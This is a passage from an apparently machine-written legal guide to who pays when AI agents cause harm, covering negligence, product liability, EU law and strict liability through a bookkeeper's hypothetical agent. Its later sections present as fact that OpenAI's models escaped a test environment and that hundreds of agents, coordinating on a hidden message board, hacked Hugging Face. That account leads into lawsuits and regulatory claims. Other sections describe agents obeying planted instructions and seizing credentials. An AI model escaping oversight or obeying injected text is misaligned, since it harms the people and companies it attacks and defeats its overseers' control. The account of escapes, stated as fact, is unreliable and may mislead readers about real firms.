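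The statement is firmer on autonomous acts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the statement's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for them, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This conclusion comes from the discussion of causation, which addresses whether the AI's own act breaks the link between a party's carelessness and the harm. Liability is not automatic, because the wholesaler would still have to prove a duty and a breach.

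When criminals misuse an AI, the statement compares its developer or deployer to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for a stabbing. Exceptions apply if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. A hosting company that sold agents with open control pages might fall within either exception. The comparison fits the bookkeeper less well because the bookkeeper, unlike a knife manufacturer, has access to the victim's property.

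Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* applies the statement to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and infers that judges are unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an answer. That is a fair reading, but the statement does not address the incident, and no English court has ruled on it.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to ask before travelling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because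 the chatbot was just part of the website.

The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not treat the chatbot as an employee, so its decision supports the tool approach. But the customer in that case had relied on what the airline told him, while the wholesaler did not rely on anything the bookkeeper's agent told it. An American court also need not follow a Canadian tribunal's decision.

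*Mobley v. Workday* is easy to misread because the "agent" in the ruling is the company Workday, not its software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleged that it rejected him because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue. She held that Workday could be liable under anti-discrimination law as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

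The alleged agent was the company Workday, not its software. The judge had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The ruling would help the wholesaler only by loose analogy. A court may be unwilling to treat a hosting company as a passive supplier if the company's service makes decisions its customers used to make. But the judge was interpreting statutes that expressly mention agents, and no such statute covers the erased records.

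### When the agent's promise binds its owner

An agent can also make a deal its owner never wanted, which is a question of contract law. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An "electronic agent" under the act is an automated program, not a legal agent. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

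Gervais and Nay find the intent this condition requires in the owner's decision to deploy the system for transactions. Their reasoning works well for a shop that lets software accept orders. It is less convincing for Sebastian Heyneman, who asked for a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos and woke up to a sponsorship he could not afford.

If a human assistant had agreed to the sponsorship, the businessman would rely on apparent authority, which binds a principal if the other side reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The assistant's own assurances would not be enough. An AI agent is not a legal agent, but a court could apply the same test by looking at how the exchange appeared from outside. American contract law already judges agreement that way. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), which Gervais and Nay discuss, the court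 enforced a man's written agreement to sell his farm even though he claimed he had been joking.

If the messages came from Heyneman's own account with no sign that software had written them, the businessman had good reason to think Heyneman had agreed. If the agent had introduced itself as an AI system looking for meetings, a careful businessman would have asked whether its owner had approved the price. Other facts could matter too, such as whether both sides treated the messages as final. Swiss law might have governed the deal, but no court had to decide the matter.

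An owner might also argue that the agent contracted by mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs in Singapore exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that this was a breach of contract. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program did only what its code required. An AI agent generates its words during the negotiation, so the programmer's state of mind is a poor guide. A court would do better to ask whether the other side knew of the agent's error or deliberately tried to cause it.

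If an intruder orders goods through someone's agent, the owner has not consented and is generally not bound, just as with a forged signature. But an owner who left the agent unsecured might still be unable to deny the deal to a seller who reasonably relied on it.

### Entering a website that forbids agents

An owner can let an agent use the owner's account, but the company that runs the website may object. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it.

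Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that a district judge granted an injunction in March 2026, finding that Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. According to Stockopedia, one judge suggested during the appeal that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers.

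The Ninth Circuit disagreed and lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the technical reasoning. The browser runs on the user's computer and contacts Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

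The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had gained "access" under the hacking law and its California equivalent. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. It expressly left tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's power to control its users through its terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead.

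On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator answers for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

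The reasoning may not protect a hosting company. If the bookkeeper's agent runs on the company's server, that server contacts the wholesaler's system directly. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to enter Facebook through consenting users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. A hosted agent is closer to Power Ventures' service than Comet is. But the wholesaler's case is weaker than Facebook's because it never told anyone to stop. It gave the bookkeeper a working login and, as far as the example goes, had no rule against passing it to software. If its terms forbade AI agents, it would have a contract claim that doesn't depend on who "accessed" the system.

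### An agent the firm did not know about

Now suppose the bookkeeper works for an accountancy firm. The wholesaler gave the firm the login, and she installed the agent on her work computer without telling anyone. She configured it as carelessly as before, and the agent erased the records.

The firm probably answers for her. Reconciling accounts is her job, and she is still doing that job when she chooses a bad or secret way to do it, just as the driver was still doing his when he blocked a rival's bus. For the same reason, a written ban on AI agents would help the firm less than it might expect. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* (2026) confirms that the UK legal statement treats an employee's wrongful use of AI like any other wrong by an employee.

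In the English case *Ilkiw v Samuels* (1963), a lorry driver let another man move his lorry without asking whether the man could drive. He could not, and someone was injured. The Court of Appeal held the driver's employer liable for the driver's carelessness in handing over the wheel, so it did not need to decide whether the employer also answered for the other man. Similarly, the firm is liable because its employee was careless with the agent, and a court need not treat the agent as a second employee.

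Vicarious liability lets the wholesaler claim from the firm only what it could claim from her. If she owed no duty to guard against an intruder, or if the wholesaler's loss is purely economic and no exception applies, the claim against the firm for her conduct fails. The wholesaler might do better to sue the firm for its own carelessness, for example if managers knew that staff were using agents and ignored it, or gave every employee a login that could delete records. The firm also accepted the login itself, so the wholesaler's relationship is with the firm.

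The result is different if the employee was careful. She might have tested the agent on a copy, given it a read-only login and switched on approvals, but it then found an administrator's password in an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS found its token. If nobody at the firm was careless, the firm has no human wrong to answer for, and present law does not make it answer for the agent. The firm might not be liable under Lior's analogy either. An employee who secretly brings in a friend to do her filing does not usually make that friend the firm's employee, and a court could say the same of software the firm never chose.

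The firm would also have a good defense if she had used the agent for her own purposes. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, although his job had given him the data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A bookkeeper who told her agent to wipe the wholesaler's records out of spite would be in much the same position as the auditor. The answer would be less clear if an agent she used for a private tax business in the evenings had found the wholesaler's login on her computer, because the agent was doing her private work but keeping the login safe was part of her job.

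## Decide whether the developer sold a defective product

If the bookkeeper has no money and the hosting company took reasonable care, the wholesaler may have to claim against whoever made the agent. Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without having bought anything from it. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle, and creates liability however careful the maker was. A design defect is present in every copy. The third kind is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings.

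Software seldom has manufacturing defects, because every copy of a release is the same. Herbosch notes that harmful AI outputs mostly stem from training and that the law usually treats them as design defects, which are harder to prove. He suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that the developer would be liable without proof of carelessness. This would do little for the wholesaler, because training had nothing to do with the open control page or the missing approval step. Training might explain why an agent erased records on its own initiative, but the wholesaler would have to prove that.

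### How American courts judge a design

Courts use two main tests for a defect. Under § 402A of the Restatement (Second), a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under § 2 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability (1998), the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The second test is close to the Hand formula, applied to the developer's design instead of the owner's conduct.

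California has let claimants use either approach since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help the wholesaler a good deal, since the developer has the test results. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California confined the consumer test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. An ordinary user probably expects an agent to refuse orders from strangers, but few people have settled expectations about how it should handle invisible text in an invoice, so the wholesaler should prepare to argue about risks and benefits.

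Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts that consider AI socially useful will impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That would make less of a difference in states that already require proof of a better design, because courts weigh much the same things under both tests.

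Lior, whom Axios also interviewed, points out that a court can sometimes infer fault without looking inside the AI. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that is good evidence that something was wrong. An agent that erases a wholesaler's order history when its owner asked for matching invoices looks similar. The inference is weaker if an outsider may have interfered, which is another reason to preserve the log.

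### Whether an agent is a product

Under § 19 of the Restatement (Third), products are mainly physical goods. Other things count if people distribute and use them in much the same way, but services do not. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to work as designed.

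The best-known AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

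Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google before trial, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). At an early stage of the case, one trial judge accepted the argument that chatbot apps can be products. No appeal court reviewed it and other judges need not follow it, so eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* goes too far in crediting the litigation with establishing the point.

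Florida is now making the same argument against OpenAI. The state's June 2026 suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability, PPC Land (2026) reports. The suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. An agent is an easier case than a chatbot in that the rule protecting ideas has little bearing on the wholesaler's claim, which is about a deletion rather than anything the software wrote.

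Strict product liability also depends on who sold the agent, because it applies to businesses that sell or distribute products commercially. An open-source project that gives its code away may not be strictly liable, although its programmers could still be liable for negligence. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but the wholesaler never accepted the licence. The wholesaler has a stronger claim against the hosting company, which charged for a ready-configured agent. The company would reply that it sold a service rather than a product, but the wholesaler could answer that Character.AI also ran on its maker's servers.

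The AI company supplied only the model, which is a component. Component makers are generally liable if the part was defective or if they took a substantial role in building it into a defective product. A model that readily obeys planted instructions might be defective, but an open control page would not make the model defective.

Even if the wholesaler showed that the design was defective, it would again have to argue that the erased records are property, because American product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself.

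### Safer designs and what they cost

The wholesaler could criticise three features of the agent. The table sets out an alternative to each.

| Feature | Safer design | Cost to the user | Version of the example it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control page open to the internet from installation | Access only from the same computer until the owner sets up a login | A few minutes of setup for remote access | Takeover |
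| Passwords and keys saved in a readable file | An encrypted store, and keys that expire quickly | More setup, and overnight tasks that stop when a key expires | Takeover, if the intruder copied the wholesaler's login |
| No approval before costly acts | A request before large payments or deletion of other people's data | Interruptions, and work that waits until morning | Misled agent and own-initiative act |

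Leaving the page open is very hard to justify. OpenClaw's regular installation already kept the page closed, while its container image did not, so a closed design was feasible. A host that sold the container version without a firewall would have to explain why customers needed the page to be open to strangers.

Unprotected keys seem just as serious a flaw, but the wholesaler might fail to prove that they caused the harm. An agent that works while its owner sleeps must be able to unlock its own keys, so an intruder who controls the agent can tell it to use them. In the takeover version, the stranger ordered the agent to delete the records and didn't need to copy the login. Encryption would have helped only if the stranger had copied the login and used it from another machine.

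The approval step is the closest question, because people use agents to avoid supervising them. A court should also consider how a design affects all users, and the earlier calculation covered only the bookkeeper. Suppose approving every deletion and payment takes each user five hours a year, worth $250, and cuts the yearly chance of a serious mistake by a quarter of a percentage point. The step is worthwhile for the bookkeeper, whose agent could cause a $200,000 loss, because it avoids $500 in expected losses, but not for a student whose agent could do at most $2,000 of damage, because it avoids only $5.

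A developer could therefore reasonably refuse to make every user approve every deletion, but it would have more trouble defending an agent that never asks for approval. The software could ask only when an act affects somebody else's data or would remove more than, say, 20 records at once. Most users would rarely see such a request, so they would be less likely to approve it without reading it. The agent could also copy each record before deleting it, which needs no attention from the owner. The wholesaler could then have restored its records from the copies, though the bookkeeper's computer would hold more of other people's data and become a better target for thieves.

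The wholesaler would struggle to prove that a model immune to planted instructions existed when the developer released the agent. It should argue instead that the software let a misled model do too much. For example, the software could have stopped the agent from deleting anything after it read a stranger's email, until the owner restored that power. This would inconvenience only owners whose agents need to both read strangers' emails and delete things.

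A later fix can help show that a safer design was feasible. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using improvements made after the injury to prove a defect. In the takeover, the developer released the update before the intrusion, so the rule would not exclude it. But the developer would use the same update to show that the bookkeeper was careless in not installing it.

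### When the owner ignored a warning

Under § 2 of the Restatement (Third), a product is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without them. The warning's placement matters because owners can easily miss a sentence in the online documentation, whereas a message that appears when they make the control page accessible from the internet reaches them as they are deciding. If the bookkeeper received a clear message and clicked past it, the claim for inadequate warning would probably fail, because a better warning would not have changed the outcome.

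The wholesaler could still claim that the design was defective, but the authorities disagree about whether a warning defeats that claim. Under the official commentary to § 402A, a seller may assume that people will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) rejects that approach and requires the manufacturer to adopt a safer design if one is reasonable and a warning would leave a significant risk. The highest court in Massachusetts took a similar view in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), where a garbage truck's compacting blade had severed a worker's foot. It held that a warning may not excuse a manufacturer who could have prevented a serious injury by a slight change in design.

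The case for requiring a safer design is stronger when the victim is a stranger. The wholesaler never saw the warning and could not have acted on it. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft allegedly fell out and sent the car into another vehicle. The Supreme Court of California held that bystanders can sue over defective products and deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product or choose another.

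Herbosch cautions that always holding developers liable could discourage them from releasing useful but imperfect tools, even when users understand the risks. This argument works for the control page, which the bookkeeper can close in a few minutes. It is weaker for planted instructions, because she can't make the model better at recognising them, and a warning that the agent may obey hidden text would alarm her without helping her decide what to do.

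So a warning would probably protect a developer whose software kept the page closed until an owner deliberately opened it, because that developer had already supplied the safer design. A warning should give much less protection to a developer that supplied the page open and relied on owners to read the manual.

### How the EU directive treats software

EU law will soon resolve several of these questions. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An agent service first sold in February 2026 would stay under the 1985 directive unless a later change was substantial enough to make it a new product. English law still uses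 the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive and leaves it doubtful whether software sold on its own is a product.

Under the new directive, software is a product. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. Liability does not depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider security requirements, foreseeable use and whether the product can keep learning after sale. The recitals also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

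The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for users' personal data usually counts as commercial. The volunteers behind a project such as OpenClaw would generally be exempt, but a company that builds their code into a paid service can be liable for its defects. The bookkeeper's hosting company would therefore face a claim even if a volunteer wrote the faulty code. If she had installed the free version on her laptop, the only manufacturer the victim could sue might be the AI company, and only for a defect in the model.

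None of this helps the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. To see what it does cover, suppose the bookkeeper also does tax returns for private clients and her agent harms some of them.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler's erased order records | No |
| A private client's erased family photographs | Yes, for the cost of restoring them, but not if the client can restore them free from a backup |
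| A client's medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| A client's savings, paid out to a fraudster | Probably not, as pure economic loss |
| A client's leaked tax file | Not for the breach of privacy alone, though data-protection law may provide a claim |

A client who lost photographs would find it easier to prove their case than the wholesaler would. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused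 the damage. The defendant may rebut each presumption.

A victim who sues a careless owner gets none of this help. According to Herbosch, the EU considered a presumption of causality for victims of AI generally but did not adopt it.

A developer is not liable for a defect that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed while the product was under its control. That defence would fail for planted instructions, because researchers have demonstrated them many times. The developer can usually also avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale, but not if the cause was software within its control or a missing security update.

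### Whether the owner's carelessness reduces the developer's bill

The most important rule for an unsecured agent is in Article 13. A third party's act or omission that also contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Fault by the victim, or by someone for whom the victim is responsible, may reduce or eliminate that liability.

Suppose restoring the client's photographs costs €8,000. The host supplied the agent with an open control page, and the bookkeeper ignored three messages telling her to close it. The host still owes the client the full €8,000, though it may then try to recover part of that from the bookkeeper under national law. If the erased photographs had been the bookkeeper's own, her carelessness could have reduced what the host owed her.

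An intruder is also a third party, so the host cannot reduce the client's claim by blaming the intruder. A contract cannot change this either, because the directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person.

But Article 13 applies only once the claimant has established a defect. If the software was reasonably safe and the bookkeeper deliberately exposed it, there is no product liability to reduce. The answer is less clear if the bookkeeper skipped an update. The recitals suggest that a manufacturer should not be liable for the lack of a safety update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. If the flaw was in the code from the start, though, the client could argue that the product was already defective and that the bookkeeper's delay was just a third party's omission. The courts will have to decide which view is right.

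### Laws that put security duties on makers

Some legislatures have regulated manufacturers before anyone is harmed, instead of relying on owners to fix insecure settings. The first of these laws covered physical devices such as cameras and routers, and only the newest clearly covers an agent supplied as software.

| Law | Date | Main duties | Does it cover a software agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | In force since 1 January 2020 | Reasonable security features, which for remote login can mean a unique password or one the user must set before first use | No, only physical devices |
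| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | Duties in force since 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws and a published minimum period for security updates | Not if the owner installs it on an ordinary laptop |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, security updates and handling of reported flaws | Generally yes, if supplied commercially |

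California's law also places no duty on a device maker for unrelated software that the user adds, and it gives victims no right to sue for a breach. The UK law covers consumer devices that can connect to a network, but excludes most laptops and desktop computers. An agent built into a smart speaker might come within both laws as part of the device, but the bookkeeper's agent would not.

The Cyber Resilience Act fits agents much better. Manufacturers must supply products with secure settings by default and, where appropriate, install security updates automatically while letting users opt out. Products must also be able to record relevant activity, such as access to data. With these protections, the bookkeeper would not have had to know about the open page or the missing update, and the investigators might have had a better log. The act exempts non-commercial open-source software and places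 lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects used in business. An agent that customers reach only through a host's website may also fall outside the act, unless the online service is part of a product that the same company supplies.

From December 2027, a client who lost photographs through an insecure default could also cite the breach of the act when asking a court to presume that the agent was defective under the product liability directive. The act would help less against planted instructions, because no default password or software update has yet stopped models from following them.

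### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

The first major lawsuits over what an autonomous agent did to another company concern OpenAI's own use of its models, not a product it sold. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its escaped models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The dispute is over whether OpenAI broke the law.

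Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out its allegations, many of them drawn from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR, which evaluates AI models. LASST alleges that OpenAI tested the agents' hacking skills without its usual filters against dangerous cyber activity. The agents allegedly reached the internet by 26 May through a flaw in a shared software tool and took control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, according to the complaint. About 700 agents then took part in the attack.

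LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which forbids anyone to access a computer, or cause it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". It cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers had "actual knowledge" or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The alleged decision to restart the tests after an escape is useful evidence that OpenAI knew the agents could get out, but weaker evidence that anyone knew they would enter Hugging Face.

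LASST also has to show that it was harmed, because it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, provided the organisation did not spend that time on the lawsuit. LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access and unsafe practices, not damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit.

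California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit in the same court on 16 November. It appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. He argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about their safety.

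The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing but reported 27 publicly, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). The two figures may use different definitions, so the court would need to check this before treating the gap as concealment. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. It seeks an injunction, repayment of money and profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

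OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. These later steps do not address the allegations about what it knew in May and June. No ruling had been reported in either lawsuit by early December 2026, so the allegations about OpenAI's knowledge and motives remain unproven.

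In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld public nuisance liability against former lead paint makers that had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta has to persuade a judge that the risk of future escapes from a laboratory comparably interferes with the public's rights, and the Hugging Face attack alone may not be enough to show this.

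The evidence in these cases could still matter in a later product claim. If OpenAI had working filters and switched them off, a claimant could point to them as an alternative the company already had. OpenAI could answer that it would learn little from a test of hacking skills if filters stopped the model from hacking. The more promising alternative would then be a properly sealed test environment, which would have kept the agents away from other companies without making the test less useful.

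Hugging Face has not sued, although LASST's founder calls it the obvious potential plaintiff. If it did, it could seek damages for its own losses, which neither existing suit does. A court would then have to decide what a developer owes a company that the developer's agents have attacked. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

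## Decide whether anyone should pay without fault

Suppose the bookkeeper, the hosting company and the developers all took reasonable care, and the agent still erased the wholesaler's records. A negligence claim fails, and an American product claim usually fails too unless somebody could have used a safer design. The wholesaler can then recover only under strict liability. Two old strict liability rules might apply to an AI agent, one for people who keep dangerous animals and one for people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities.

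### Tigers, dogs and cattle

Under § 22 of the Restatement (Third), the owner of a wild animal must pay for the physical harm it does, even if the owner took great care to confine it. A wild animal belongs to a kind that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The owner is liable even if the particular animal is gentle. In the English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a trained elephant, which chased it and knocked down a booth, injuring a performer. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus liable because elephants as a class are dangerous.

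The rule for pets, in § 23, is narrower. The owner pays without proof of carelessness only if the harm came from a dangerous tendency that was abnormal for the animal's kind and that the owner knew or had reason to know about. The usual example is a dog that has already bitten someone.

These rules cover only animals, so a judge would have to extend them. The pet rule might apply if the bookkeeper's agent had deleted one of her own entries in August, but her lawyer would answer that deleting the wrong thing is a common failing in agents and so isn't abnormal for the kind. The more widespread a fault becomes, the more an agent resembles a wild animal rather than a vicious dog. But the comparison with a wild animal is still weak, because most agents cannot injure anybody and the owner chooses which powers to give them.

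Farm animals are a better match. Under § 21, a farmer whose cattle stray into a neighbour's field pays for the damage, even though cattle are common, useful and usually harmless. An agent that gets into another firm's records and ruins them does much the same. The wholesaler's claim is harder to make because it gave the bookkeeper a login that could delete records, which is like opening the gate to the cattle.

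The wild-animal rule suits a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) under test much better. The developer keeps it in an enclosure because it may do harm outside, and few others keep one. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that over 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack had organised themselves through an unapproved message board, where they shared over 70,000 messages and files. But the rule covers physical harm, and Hugging Face suffered an intrusion into its computers.

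### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), contractors built a reservoir for a Lancashire mill owner, and the water broke through disused shafts into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself. The House of Lords still made him pay, because he had put his land to a "non-natural" use by collecting something likely to do harm if it escaped.

English judges have since narrowed the rule. *Transco v Stockport* (2004) confined it to exceptional dangers and to damage to land or interests in land. OpenAI's models escaped in the everyday sense, but nothing left OpenAI's land and damaged land belonging to Hugging Face, so an English claim under the rule would almost certainly fail.

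American law is more open. Under § 20 of the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Many courts still weigh together the six factors in § 520 of the Restatement (Second).

| Factor in § 520 | Personal agent | Frontier model in a hacking test |
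|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Doubtful, since most losses are of data or money | Stronger, though the known losses are also mostly of data |
| Harm likely to be great | Usually limited by the credentials the owner supplied | Yes, because the model can break into systems nobody gave it |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Partly met, but the owner can withhold the most dangerous powers | Disputed |
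| Not in common use | Probably failed by late 2026 | Met, since only a few companies run such tests |
| Unsuitable place | Hardly relevant | Arguably met if the test system can reach the internet |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Unlikely | Unlikely, since the tests also help defenders |

An activity is in common use if a large part of the community carries it on. That is why drivers are not strictly liable, although cars kill far more people than blasting does. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that banks, retailers and airlines are using agents for a widening range of work. As agents spread, the common-use factor favours owners more, even if the total harm rises. The wholesaler could describe the activity more narrowly, as running an agent with power to delete other people's records. A judge would probably see that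 as a careless way of carrying on a common activity, which is a matter for negligence.

For the frontier model, the dispute is over whether reasonable care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway spent nearly $1 million on the clean-up. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because careful maintenance of the car could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. OpenAI could likewise argue that a properly sealed test environment would have prevented the harm. A claimant would reply that test environments are evidently very hard to seal. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that agents escaping their test environments and hacking organisations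 went from unprecedented to "seemingly routine" within weeks. That supports the claimant, but the same pattern would appear if several companies had been careless in the same way.

Physical harm may be the larger obstacle. Frontier models could plausibly cause it, since hospitals and water systems run on computers. According to a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told senators about a model that had led attackers into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 password attacks. But people were directing that attack, so it is better evidence about misuse than about models being tested. On balance, a personal agent fairly clearly fails the American legal test, while a frontier model being tested has a real but uncertain chance of meeting it.

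Where an activity does qualify for strict liability, a stranger's crime may not excuse the person responsible for the activity. In 1973, thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide a theft. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable for the damage to surrounding buildings. English law is more favourable to defendants. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded the tenant below. The Privy Council held that the building's occupier was not liable for a stranger's malicious act. The Alaskan rule would matter most to a developer whose dangerous model an intruder had stolen or taken over.

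### How much people do, as well as how carefully

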